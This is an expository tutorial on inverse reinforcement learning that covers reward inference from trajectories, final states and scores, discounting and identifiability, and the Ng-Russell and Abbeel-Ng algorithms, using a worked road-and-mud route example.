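# Inferring reward functions from behaviour, outcomes and scores with inverse reinforcement learning

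## The problem: working back from behaviour and results to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. IRL represents its aim as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how desirable that situation is. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that gives IRL its name, a program is given a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves for that reward. In IRL, the observer would start with the moves and try to infer the reward.

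An observer may have evidence other than behaviour, and sometimes has only the final state or a judge's score for the whole performance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the general task as learning an unknown target reward from feedback about it. Much of what an observer can conclude depends on the kind of feedback.

### States, policies and returns

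Most work on IRL describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices that follow one another in time. An MDP has five parts:

- a set S of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s), the number that goes with being in state s;
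- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Some authors let the reward also depend on the action or the next state, but a reward that depends only on the current state is enough to begin with.

A policy π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. When an agent follows a policy from a starting state s₀, the result is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that run:

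τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …)

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ to the power of its time step:

G(τ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor visibly affects behaviour. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson describes a robot that earns 1 on reaching its destination and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, every route that reaches the destination is worth the same. With γ = 0.9, arriving after two steps is worth 0.81 and arriving after five is worth about 0.59, so the robot's best choice is the shortest path.

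Transitions may be random, and the policy may be too, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a state under a policy is the average:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, actions from π ]

Value also has a recursive form, which is how most algorithms compute it. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next:

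V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the Bellman equation for that highest value, V*. Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Comparing Q* across actions shows how much value one choice gains or loses relative to another.

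### Three routes to a goal

For example, a traveller can reach a goal by three routes over two kinds of ground, road and mud. Each route is a list of states starting at time 0, and the episode ends at the goal, after which there is no reward.

Three features describe each state. The feature φ_road is 1 on road and 0 elsewhere, and φ_mud and φ_goal work the same way for mud and the goal. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The traveller's true weights are −1 for road, −5 for mud and 10 for the goal, so the traveller mildly dislikes walking, strongly dislikes mud and wants to arrive. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

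| Route | States from time 0 | Discounted rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | road, road, road, goal | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 | 4.58 |
| B | mud, goal | −5 + 9 | 4.0 |
| C | road, mud, goal | −1 − 4.5 + 8.1 | 2.6 |

Route A is best, although it is the longest. Applying the recursion backwards from the goal gives the same answer. The goal is worth 10, so the last road state is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the one before it 6.2, and the first 4.58.

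Route A's advantage over route B is small and depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, the delay reduces the value of reaching the goal so much that A is worth only 2.68, while B is worth 3.0. The ranking changes at a γ of about 0.84. Two travellers who feel the same about mud could choose different routes because one is less patient, and an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will attribute the difference to their feelings about mud.

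### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 in a short paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. An observer has records of an agent's behaviour in a range of circumstances, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical world, including the agent's body. The task is to find the reward function that the agent is optimising.

Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the question in terms of an MDP. The observer knows how an optimal agent behaves and everything about the MDP except R. Ng and Russell worked through three versions. In the first two, the observer has the agent's entire policy. One has few enough states to list a reward for each, while the other may have infinitely many, and the observer builds the reward from features. In the last and most realistic version, the observer has only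 a finite set of trajectories. The difficulty in all three is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem more loosely and covers more methods: given an MDP without its reward and a set of trajectories from an expert, determine the reward that "best explains" the trajectories. This may mean a reward under which the demonstrator (the agent under observation) could not have done better, or one under which the observed choices were merely likely. The basic formulation also assumes that the observer sees every state and action without error, and the classical methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. Neither assumption is safe with real drivers or animals.

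One of Ng and Russell's two reasons for wanting a solution was scientific. Reinforcement learning looked promising as a model of how people and animals learn, but such a model needs a reward function, and nobody can observe an animal's reward function directly. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. A foraging bee presumably weighs nectar against distance and danger, and a biologist who sets those weights in advance assumes what they might have learned from the bee's behaviour.

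The other, practical reason was that engineers often want an agent to do something whose reward is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2017), in an encyclopedia entry titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. A good driver balances speed, following distance, choice of lane, frequency of lane changes and distance from the kerb, and a hand-written reward has to weight each of these against the others. Arora and Doshi try writing a reward for a car joining a motorway, with +1 for closing the difference in speed between the merging car and the traffic and −1 for widening it. This gets the car to match the traffic's speed but doesn't account for the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and tune them. Demonstrations are attractive because most people who could not state these weights can still drive.

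The approach has worked on large problems. Arora and Doshi describe a project in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from flight recordings, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust report a much larger case, a 2024 Google Maps study that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips using a model with 360 million parameters. The model's recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

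Russell argued, according to Arora and Doshi, that a reward survives changes in the environment better than a policy does. This is a reason to infer the reward even though copying the demonstrator's policy would be simpler. In the three-route example, suppose the mud dries out and becomes ordinary road. A copied policy still sends the traveller along route A for a return of 4.58. A learner that knows the weights recalculates, finds that route B is now worth −1 + 9 = 8, and switches. The argument is sound provided the learner has the right weights. Other weights that favour route A in the original landscape may not favour the best route in the new one.

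### The same problem in economics

Economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices well before 1998, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust trace this work back to Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices among a few options, in which each option has a utility that is partly hidden from the researcher. John Rust extended the model in 1987 to people who plan ahead, and in 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a method that needed much less computation. The underlying model is an MDP, with the same features and weights under other names. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under untried conditions. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its history offers little evidence about a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the market would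 respond to other rates. IRL researchers more often want a reward with which to train a machine. Control engineers began working on a related problem even earlier. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given control rule is optimal for some cost function, and the field that grew from that question is called inverse optimal control.

### Trajectories, final states and scores

A full trajectory is the richest evidence of the three because it records what the agent did at every point where it could have done something else. Each choice gives a comparison between the option taken and the options passed over. But agents choose according to what they expect to happen, and the observer does not see those expectations. If the traveller takes route B, several explanations fit the same trajectory. The traveller may mind mud less than the weights above imply, since any mud weight above −4.42, with the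 others unchanged, makes B the best route. Or the traveller may have the weights above but have wrongly believed that the mud had dried, been impatient, or made a mistake.

Rawat and Rust treat the reward, beliefs and discount factor behind behaviour as jointly unknown, and an observer generally has to fix some of them to learn the others. They cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues that fixes the reward. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, then used the direction of the serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. Most IRL work instead assumes that the agent's beliefs about the environment are correct, and attributes whatever those beliefs don't explain to the reward.

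A final state contains much less information. All three routes end at the goal, so an observer who sees only the traveller standing there learns nothing about the mud. A fuller description of the final state may help. Dirty boots rule out route A, and the time of arrival (step 3 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) identifies the route. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on traces of this kind. People have already arranged their homes to suit themselves, so a newly arrived robot can treat the state of a house as evidence of what its occupants want, including things they would never think to mention.

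An agent's results depend on its skill, and in many settings on chance, as well as on what it wants. A chess player who loses wanted to win as much as the opponent did. If a road sometimes floods, two travellers can make the same choice and end the day in different places. An observer who assumes that the agent wanted the result it got will sometimes infer the opposite of its actual goal.

A score reflects the judge's reward, which may differ from the traveller's, and we can't tell from the scores alone which judge gave them. A judge who shares the traveller's weights and discounts at 0.9 gives the routes 4.58, 4.0 and 2.6. One who has the same weights but ignores delay gives 7, 5 and 4, which keeps the order but widens A's lead over B and narrows B's lead over C. A third judge, who only checks whether the traveller arrived, gives all three routes the same score, and a fourth, who cares only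 about speed, puts B first and A last.

A single score also reduces the whole run to one number. Even if the route is known and the judge is faithful, route B's score of 4.0 fits a mud weight of −5 and a goal weight of 10, but it also fits a mud weight of −0.5 and a goal weight of 5. Estimating the weights therefore requires scores for several runs with different discounted feature sums, which depend on how much road and mud each run contains and when the traveller meets them.

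## Discounted feature expectations

The return of a route depends on what the traveller meets along the way and how much the traveller likes or dislikes it. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, we can separate these two factors with simple algebra. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this separation in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to build a method for learning from demonstrations, and much of the later work on IRL starts from it.

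The value of a policy π, averaged over starting states and chance events, is

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

Substituting R(s) = w·φ(s) gives

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]

The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they can move outside the sum and the expectation:

V(π) = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations. Each entry is the total amount of one feature that the policy is expected to collect, with later amounts discounted. The vector depends on the policy, the transition probabilities and γ, but not on the weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the same derivation for features of actions as well as states.

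For a single trajectory, μ is the discounted sum of each feature, with no averaging. Route A has road at times 0, 1 and 2 and reaches the goal at time 3. At γ = 0.9, its discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for road and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the goal.

| Route | μ (road, mud, goal) | w·μ with w = (−1, −5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.71, 0, 0.729) | 4.58 |
| B | (0, 1, 0.9) | 4.0 |
| C | (1, 0.9, 0.81) | 2.6 |

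### What the identity makes possible

However complicated a policy is, k numbers are enough to work out its value under any reward built from the k features. Abbeel and Ng applied this to a simulated motorway with 15 features, including lanes and collisions. One of the two researchers drove in five styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the collision entry was 0 and the right-lane entry was about 0.60. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit other cars, the collision entry was about 0.12.

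Policies with similar feature expectations also have similar values. For any two policies,

|V(π) − V(π′)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ(π′))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ(π′)‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, which also keeps ‖w‖₂ at or below 1. A learner whose μ lies within ε of the demonstrator's then earns within ε of what the demonstrator earns, whatever the true weights are. Algorithms that match μ rely on this, because they can perform well without ever finding the right reward.

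Two routes can have similar returns even when their feature expectations are far apart. Routes A and B are 2.89 apart in feature space, and the traveller's weight vector has length 11.2, so the inequality allows their returns to differ by as much as 32, but they differ by only 0.58. B's mud lowers its return by 5, while A's road lowers its return by 2.71 and its later arrival takes another 1.71 off the value of the goal, for a total of 4.42.

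### Estimating feature expectations from demonstrations

An observer who has m trajectories and not the policy itself can average their discounted feature sums:

μ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

where i numbers the trajectories. If the traveller takes route A on three days and route B on a fourth, the estimate is (2.03, 0.25, 0.77).

Some tasks never end, so the observer has to stop recording at some time T. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the part after T can add at most γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + … = γᵀ/(1 − γ) to any entry of μ. Keeping this below ε requires

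T ≥ log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ

An error of at most 0.01 requires 8 steps at γ = 0.5, 66 at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99.

The average also varies with the trajectories that happen to be in the sample. Each entry of μ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its expectation, then gives a probability of at most 2exp(−2τ²m) that a rescaled entry is off by more than τ. With k features, the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most k times larger. Abbeel and Ng set τ so that the whole vector is within ε/2 of the truth, leaving the other ε/2 for the learner's failure to match it exactly. The result is that

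m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the learner to come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability at least 1 − δ.

For three features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 287,000 trajectories at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times as many at γ = 0.99. These numbers cover the worst case, and real problems can need far fewer. In the driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng estimated each style's μ from one two-minute trajectory, and the learned policies still resembled the styles.

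The formula assumes the trajectories are a fair sample of what the demonstrator does, but people often show only their successes. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, simulated this on an 8 × 8 grid where moves sometimes went astray. The expert's policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps, but the learner received 10,000 demonstrations that all avoided it. The learner learned the value of the goal but nothing about the danger, and its policy entered the unsafe area 82.6 per cent of the time. More demonstrations of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

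### How the assumed discount changes the inference

Every entry of μ depends on the discount factor γ, so an observer has to assume or estimate γ before inferring anything from a choice. The table below shows how the best route changes with γ when the traveller's weights are fixed. The last column gives the mud weight below which A is the best route, if the road and goal weights stay at −1 and 10.

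| γ | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best route | A is best if mud is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.12 | −2.0 | −1.6 | A | −4.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | B | −5.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 2.6 | A | −4.42 |

Suppose the mud weight is −5. If the traveller discounts at 0.5 and takes route B, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the weight is above −4.42, and so underestimate the traveller's dislike of mud. If the traveller discounts at 0.9 and takes route A, an observer who assumes 0.5 will conclude that the weight is below −5.5, and so overestimate that dislike.

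Patience doesn't affect the choice in a simple way either. When γ is below about 0.41, the traveller goes back to route A, because B's mud comes immediately and the later goal counts for very little.

γ can be read as a planning horizon. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. This is also the expected length of a run that has probability γ of continuing after each step.

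Some tasks suit a different definition of μ. If a task always stops after H steps, the sum for μ can stop there too, and γ can then equal 1. For a task that goes on indefinitely, such as keeping a car in traffic, an observer can use the long-run average of each feature per step. With features between 0 and 1, *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) gives the largest possible entry of μ as 1/(1 − γ) with discounting, H with a finite horizon and 1 with averaging. Averaging would not distinguish the three routes, because each collects a finite amount of reward and then nothing, so all three average zero.

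### Estimating the discount factor along with the reward

Most IRL algorithms take γ as given. Estimating it from the same behaviour is difficult because a change in the reward can make up for a change in γ. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how far this goes. Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy. Pick any discount factor γ̂ between 0 and 1 and any number V(s) for each state, then set

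R(s, a) = V(s) − γ̂ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

where ζ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the rest. Under this reward, every action the demonstrator takes has a value of exactly V(s), and no other action has a higher one. The observed policy is therefore optimal, and this works for every choice of γ̂.

The formula also works at γ̂ = 0, where the reward for each action taken is V(s). If V holds the traveller's true values, the states along route A get rewards of 4.58, 6.2, 8 and 10. A traveller with no concern for the future would follow route A to collect them. These rewards explain the choice, but they wrongly imply that the traveller likes walking.

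Economists separate patience from preference by restricting the reward. They often assume an exclusion restriction, meaning that some variable affects what a person can expect later but not their reward now. For example, a driver may hear that a bridge an hour ahead has closed. The closure doesn't change the road the driver is on now, so how strongly they respond by changing route reflects how much they care about the next hour.

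According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but the equation can have more than one solution. Similarly, in the three-route example, if the observer knows all the weights and sees that the traveller is exactly indifferent between A and B, γ could be about 0.41 or about 0.84. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that in some models with a parametric payoff function, the discount factor and the payoff parameters usually have a single solution. Demonstrators who share a reward but differ in patience can also help.

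### The cost of a slightly wrong discount

Studies give widely varying estimates of how steeply people discount the future, so an observer who fixes γ in advance will probably get it somewhat wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a tiny error in γ can have large effects on the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. However close the assumed γ is to the true one, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward, a distance at which the two are nearly orthogonal.

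The proof uses potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as γ is the agent's own discount factor. If the added term uses 0.9 and the agent discounts at 0.89, there is a remainder of 0.01Φ(s′). Φ can be arbitrarily large, and a Φ of 1,000 at one state leaves a remainder of 10 on each move into that state, as much as the traveller's goal is worth.

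This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and small models can behave much better. With the road and goal weights fixed, changing the assumed γ from 0.9 to 0.89 only moves the mud threshold from −4.42 to −4.53. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards may avoid the bad cases. However, it is hard to ensure that the restricted set still contains the true reward.

### Deliberately using a shorter horizon

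Even when the observer knows the true discount factor, a smaller one may give better predictions. Xu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a reward to N observed state–action pairs using a discount factor γ̂, while the demonstrator's is γ₀. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the value lost by following the learned policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²) · √( ln(|S||Π| / δ) / (2N) ) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

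Here |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term reflects overfitting: with a longer horizon, more policies could be optimal, and a small data set can't distinguish between them. The second term reflects the error from using too short a horizon, and it disappears as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The total may be lowest at an intermediate value of γ̂.

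The number of policies grows with γ̂ only because the analysis restricts which action can give the highest immediate reward in each state. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, any policy could be optimal if rewards were arbitrary, and shortening the horizon would then exclude none of them. Their experiments are therefore important. They ran two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid task with a true γ of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. Smaller discount factors produced fewer errors than 0.99 in all four, whatever the amount of data. The best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, fell as the amount of data increased, and then rose again.

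In practice the learner can choose γ̂ by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues fitted rewards to 80 per cent of the data with each of 20 discount factors and kept the factor that best predicted the remaining 20 per cent. This did almost as well as choosing γ̂ with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

A discount factor chosen this way is useful for imitation, but it doesn't measure the demonstrator's patience. The reward inferred with it is also hard to interpret as preferences, because under a short horizon the reward has to include some of the value of what comes later, as it did for route A at γ̂ = 0.

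### Demonstrators who discount hyperbolically

All of this assumes that each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what IRL can learn from people who discount this way. The identity V = w·μ still holds at the start of a run, with 1/(1 + kt) in place of γᵗ. For k = 1, route A's vector becomes (1.83, 0, 0.25). But a hyperbolic discounter may make a plan and later prefer to abandon it.

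In their gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can't explain the naive person's behaviour with these rewards, because paying 1 for nothing is never optimal. The observer would have to suppose that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships.

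Even with the right discount function, behaviour may not determine the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps, several rewards remain possible after unlimited observations of a hyperbolic discounter. These rewards predict the same behaviour for that person but lead to different policies for an exponential discounter, unless both discounters give the same weight to a delay of one step. The same is true of two exponential discounters with different values of γ. Learning a reward under one discount function and using it under another therefore risks choosing the wrong policy, for example when advising the gym-goer on what a more patient person would do.

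Economists often use a simpler, two-parameter model of present bias. An immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward t steps ahead has weight βδᵗ, so β lowers the weight of every delayed reward. One exclusion restriction can identify the next period's weight, but that gives only the product βδ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a second restriction in an earlier period to help separate β from δ.

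### The limits of linear features

The separation of w from μ also depends on having the right features. Linearity alone is a weak restriction, because a feature can be any function of the state. If mud bothers the traveller only in the dark, the designer can add a feature that is 1 on dark mud and 0 elsewhere, but the designer has to think of it first.

When a feature is missing, the weights on the remaining features absorb its effect. For example, mud might lower the traveller's reward by only 2, while a fierce dog that lives beside the mud on both B and C lowers it by another 3. The returns are the same as before, and the traveller takes route A. An observer without a dog feature concludes that the mud weight is below −4.42. In a place with mud and no dog, route B would be worth −2 + 9 = 7 to the traveller, but the observer could still recommend A. More data from the original routes would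 not correct this, because the dog and the mud always appear together there.

If the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a remainder of size at most e that the features miss, then w·μ differs from any policy's true value by at most e/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng show that their learner's loss also grows in proportion to e. At γ = 0.99, however, a remainder of 0.1 per step can add up to an error of 10.

The opposite approach gives every state–action pair its own feature. μ is then the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, and w·μ can represent any reward that depends on the state and action. But k is now the number of state–action pairs, so the sample-size formula requires many more trajectories. The learned weights also carry no information about places the demonstrator never went, whereas a single weight for mud applies to mud anywhere.

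## Finding a reward under which the demonstrator does best

An observer who has settled on features and a discount factor still has to choose the weights. The earliest IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally and search for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. Many rewards meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, so each algorithm also needs a rule for choosing among them.

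### The conditions for optimality

Ng and Russell begin with a finite MDP in which the observer knows what the demonstrator does in every state. Call the demonstrator's action a*, whichever action that is in a given state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s gives the probabilities of the next states. The recursive formula for value then becomes

V = R + γP_{a*}V, and so V = (I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R

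where V and R list one number per state and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the agent takes a different action a once and then goes back to the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation brings a gain in any state. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so only the value of the next state matters, and the condition is P_{a*}V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives

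(P_{a*} − P_a)(I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

This is one inequality for each state and each alternative action. The observer knows everything in it except R, and R enters linearly.

The reward R = 0 satisfies all the inequalities, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that any constant reward also satisfies them. Each row of P_a sums to 1, so a constant cancels when we subtract one row from another.

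### Choosing one reward with a linear programme

Ng and Russell's solution is to prefer rewards that make the demonstrator's choices clearly better than the alternatives, and to prefer simple rewards. Their method maximises

Σₛ minₐ [ (P_{a*}(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R ] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the inequalities above and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s, and the minimum runs over the actions the demonstrator did not take. The first term is therefore the gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, added up over states. ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rewards, and penalising it pushes the reward to zero in most states. Without the bound R_max, doubling R would double the gap, and there would be no maximum. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably even with thousands of variables.

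We can apply the same rule to the three routes by treating each route as one option and limiting each weight to between −1 and 1. If the traveller takes route A, the leads over the other two routes at γ = 0.9 are

- over B: 2.71 w_road − w_mud − 0.171 w_goal
- over C: 1.71 w_road − 0.9 w_mud − 0.081 w_goal

The programme maximises the smaller lead minus the penalty, with these results:

| Penalty λ | Road | Mud | Goal |
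|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.081 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.081 to 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Route A is optimal under all of these weights, but none of them resembles the traveller's. The true weights, scaled to fit the same limits, are −0.1 for road, −0.5 for mud and 1 for the goal, and they give A a lead of only 0.058 over B. Weights that reward walking and penalise arrival give A a lead of 2.69 over its closest rival. The margin rule relies on the demonstrator's choices being clear-cut, but this one was close. An observer who knows more can tighten the limits. If the road and mud weights cannot be positive and the goal weight cannot be negative, the programme without a penalty returns −1 for mud and 0 for the rest, which is partly right because the traveller does dislike mud.

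Zhu and colleagues prove that the programme always returns R = 0 when the penalty λ is above some critical value, as in the last row of the table. They suggest searching for a λ just below that value to find the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour.

Ng and Russell tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, the only square with a reward. Each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Given the optimal policy, the programme recovered a reward close to the true one once the penalty was large enough. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, repeated the test and also got a close approximation. Zhu and colleagues used a 16 × 16 grid with 10 per cent random moves. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means identical up to scale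 and a random guess scores about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward was correct in 94 per cent of states, and the computation took 1.65 seconds.

These grids suit the method well because their rewards are sparse, as the penalty assumes, and the observer knows the demonstrator's action in every state, including states a real demonstrator might never visit.

### Large state spaces and sampled trajectories

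With infinitely many states, it is impossible to write down an inequality for each. Ng and Russell express the reward as a weighted sum of features and check the inequalities at a sample of states. There may be no useful reward built from the chosen features that satisfies every inequality, so the method penalises violations instead of forbidding them. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) develops this approach, with a normalisation constraint on the reward and guarantees about the effect of sampling.

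Their last algorithm needs only trajectories. It starts with a comparison set containing one random policy, then repeats two steps. First, a linear programme finds the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the demonstrator's total lead in value over the policies in the set. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds this policy to the set. The demonstrator's estimated value under any weights is w·μ̂, so the observer doesn't need to know what the demonstrator would do in unvisited states.

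Ng and Russell tested this on a continuous version of the grid, where the learned policy eventually performed about as well as the optimal one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as impractical and inefficient but an important first step. The algorithm has no stopping rule and no guarantee about the result.

### Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng supplied both by changing the aim. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's, which is enough to earn a similar return. It has four steps:

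1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E, pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Find the weights, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, that maximise the demonstrator's lead over the best policy found so far. Call this lead t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Solve the MDP for the reward w·φ(s), compute the new policy's feature expectations, add them to the list and return to step 2.

In symbols, step 2 computes

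t = max_{‖w‖₂ ≤ 1} minⱼ w·(μ_E − μⱼ)

Geometrically, t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far. An agent follows a mixture by picking one policy at random at the start and keeping to it, so the mixture's feature expectations are a weighted average of its members'. Step 2 is the problem that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, solves to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng call this version of the algorithm the max-margin version.

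The projection version avoids that optimisation by keeping a single running mixture with feature expectations μ̄. The weights are w = μ_E − μ̄, and t is the length of w. After solving the MDP, the algorithm moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ towards the new policy's μ.

If the traveller uses route A on three days and route B on the fourth, μ_E = (2.03, 0.25, 0.77). The learner starts with route C, which is 1.22 from μ_E. The first weights are (1.03, −0.65, −0.04), and the best route for them is A. The mixture of C and A closest to μ_E uses A 63 per cent of the time and is 0.095 away. The next weights are (−0.04, −0.08, 0.01), and the best route for them is B.

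The max-margin version now has all three routes on its list, so it finds the exact mixture of three-quarters A and one-quarter B and stops. But the projection version can only move its current mixture, which is still 37 per cent C, a little way towards B. The distance falls to 0.094, and one step later to 0.092.

The road weight also changed from positive to negative between the two steps. The weights at each step point from the learner's current behaviour towards the demonstrator's, and we shouldn't read them as estimates of what the traveller wants.

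### What the algorithm guarantees

When the algorithm stops, for any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the demonstrator's value. The true weights are still unknown, and they determine which policy this is. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, and Abbeel and Ng show how to cut the list to at most k + 1 candidates for k features. Alternatively, the learner can use the mixture closest to μ_E, which is within ε of the demonstrator whatever the weights are.

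Both versions stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. In the proof, each iteration shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor, √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), from a starting distance of at most √k/(1 − γ). This factor can be very close to 1. For three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof allows about 309,000 iterations, each of which involves solving an MDP. The sample-size formula given earlier covers the further error from estimating μ_E, and neither bound says anything about recovering the true reward.

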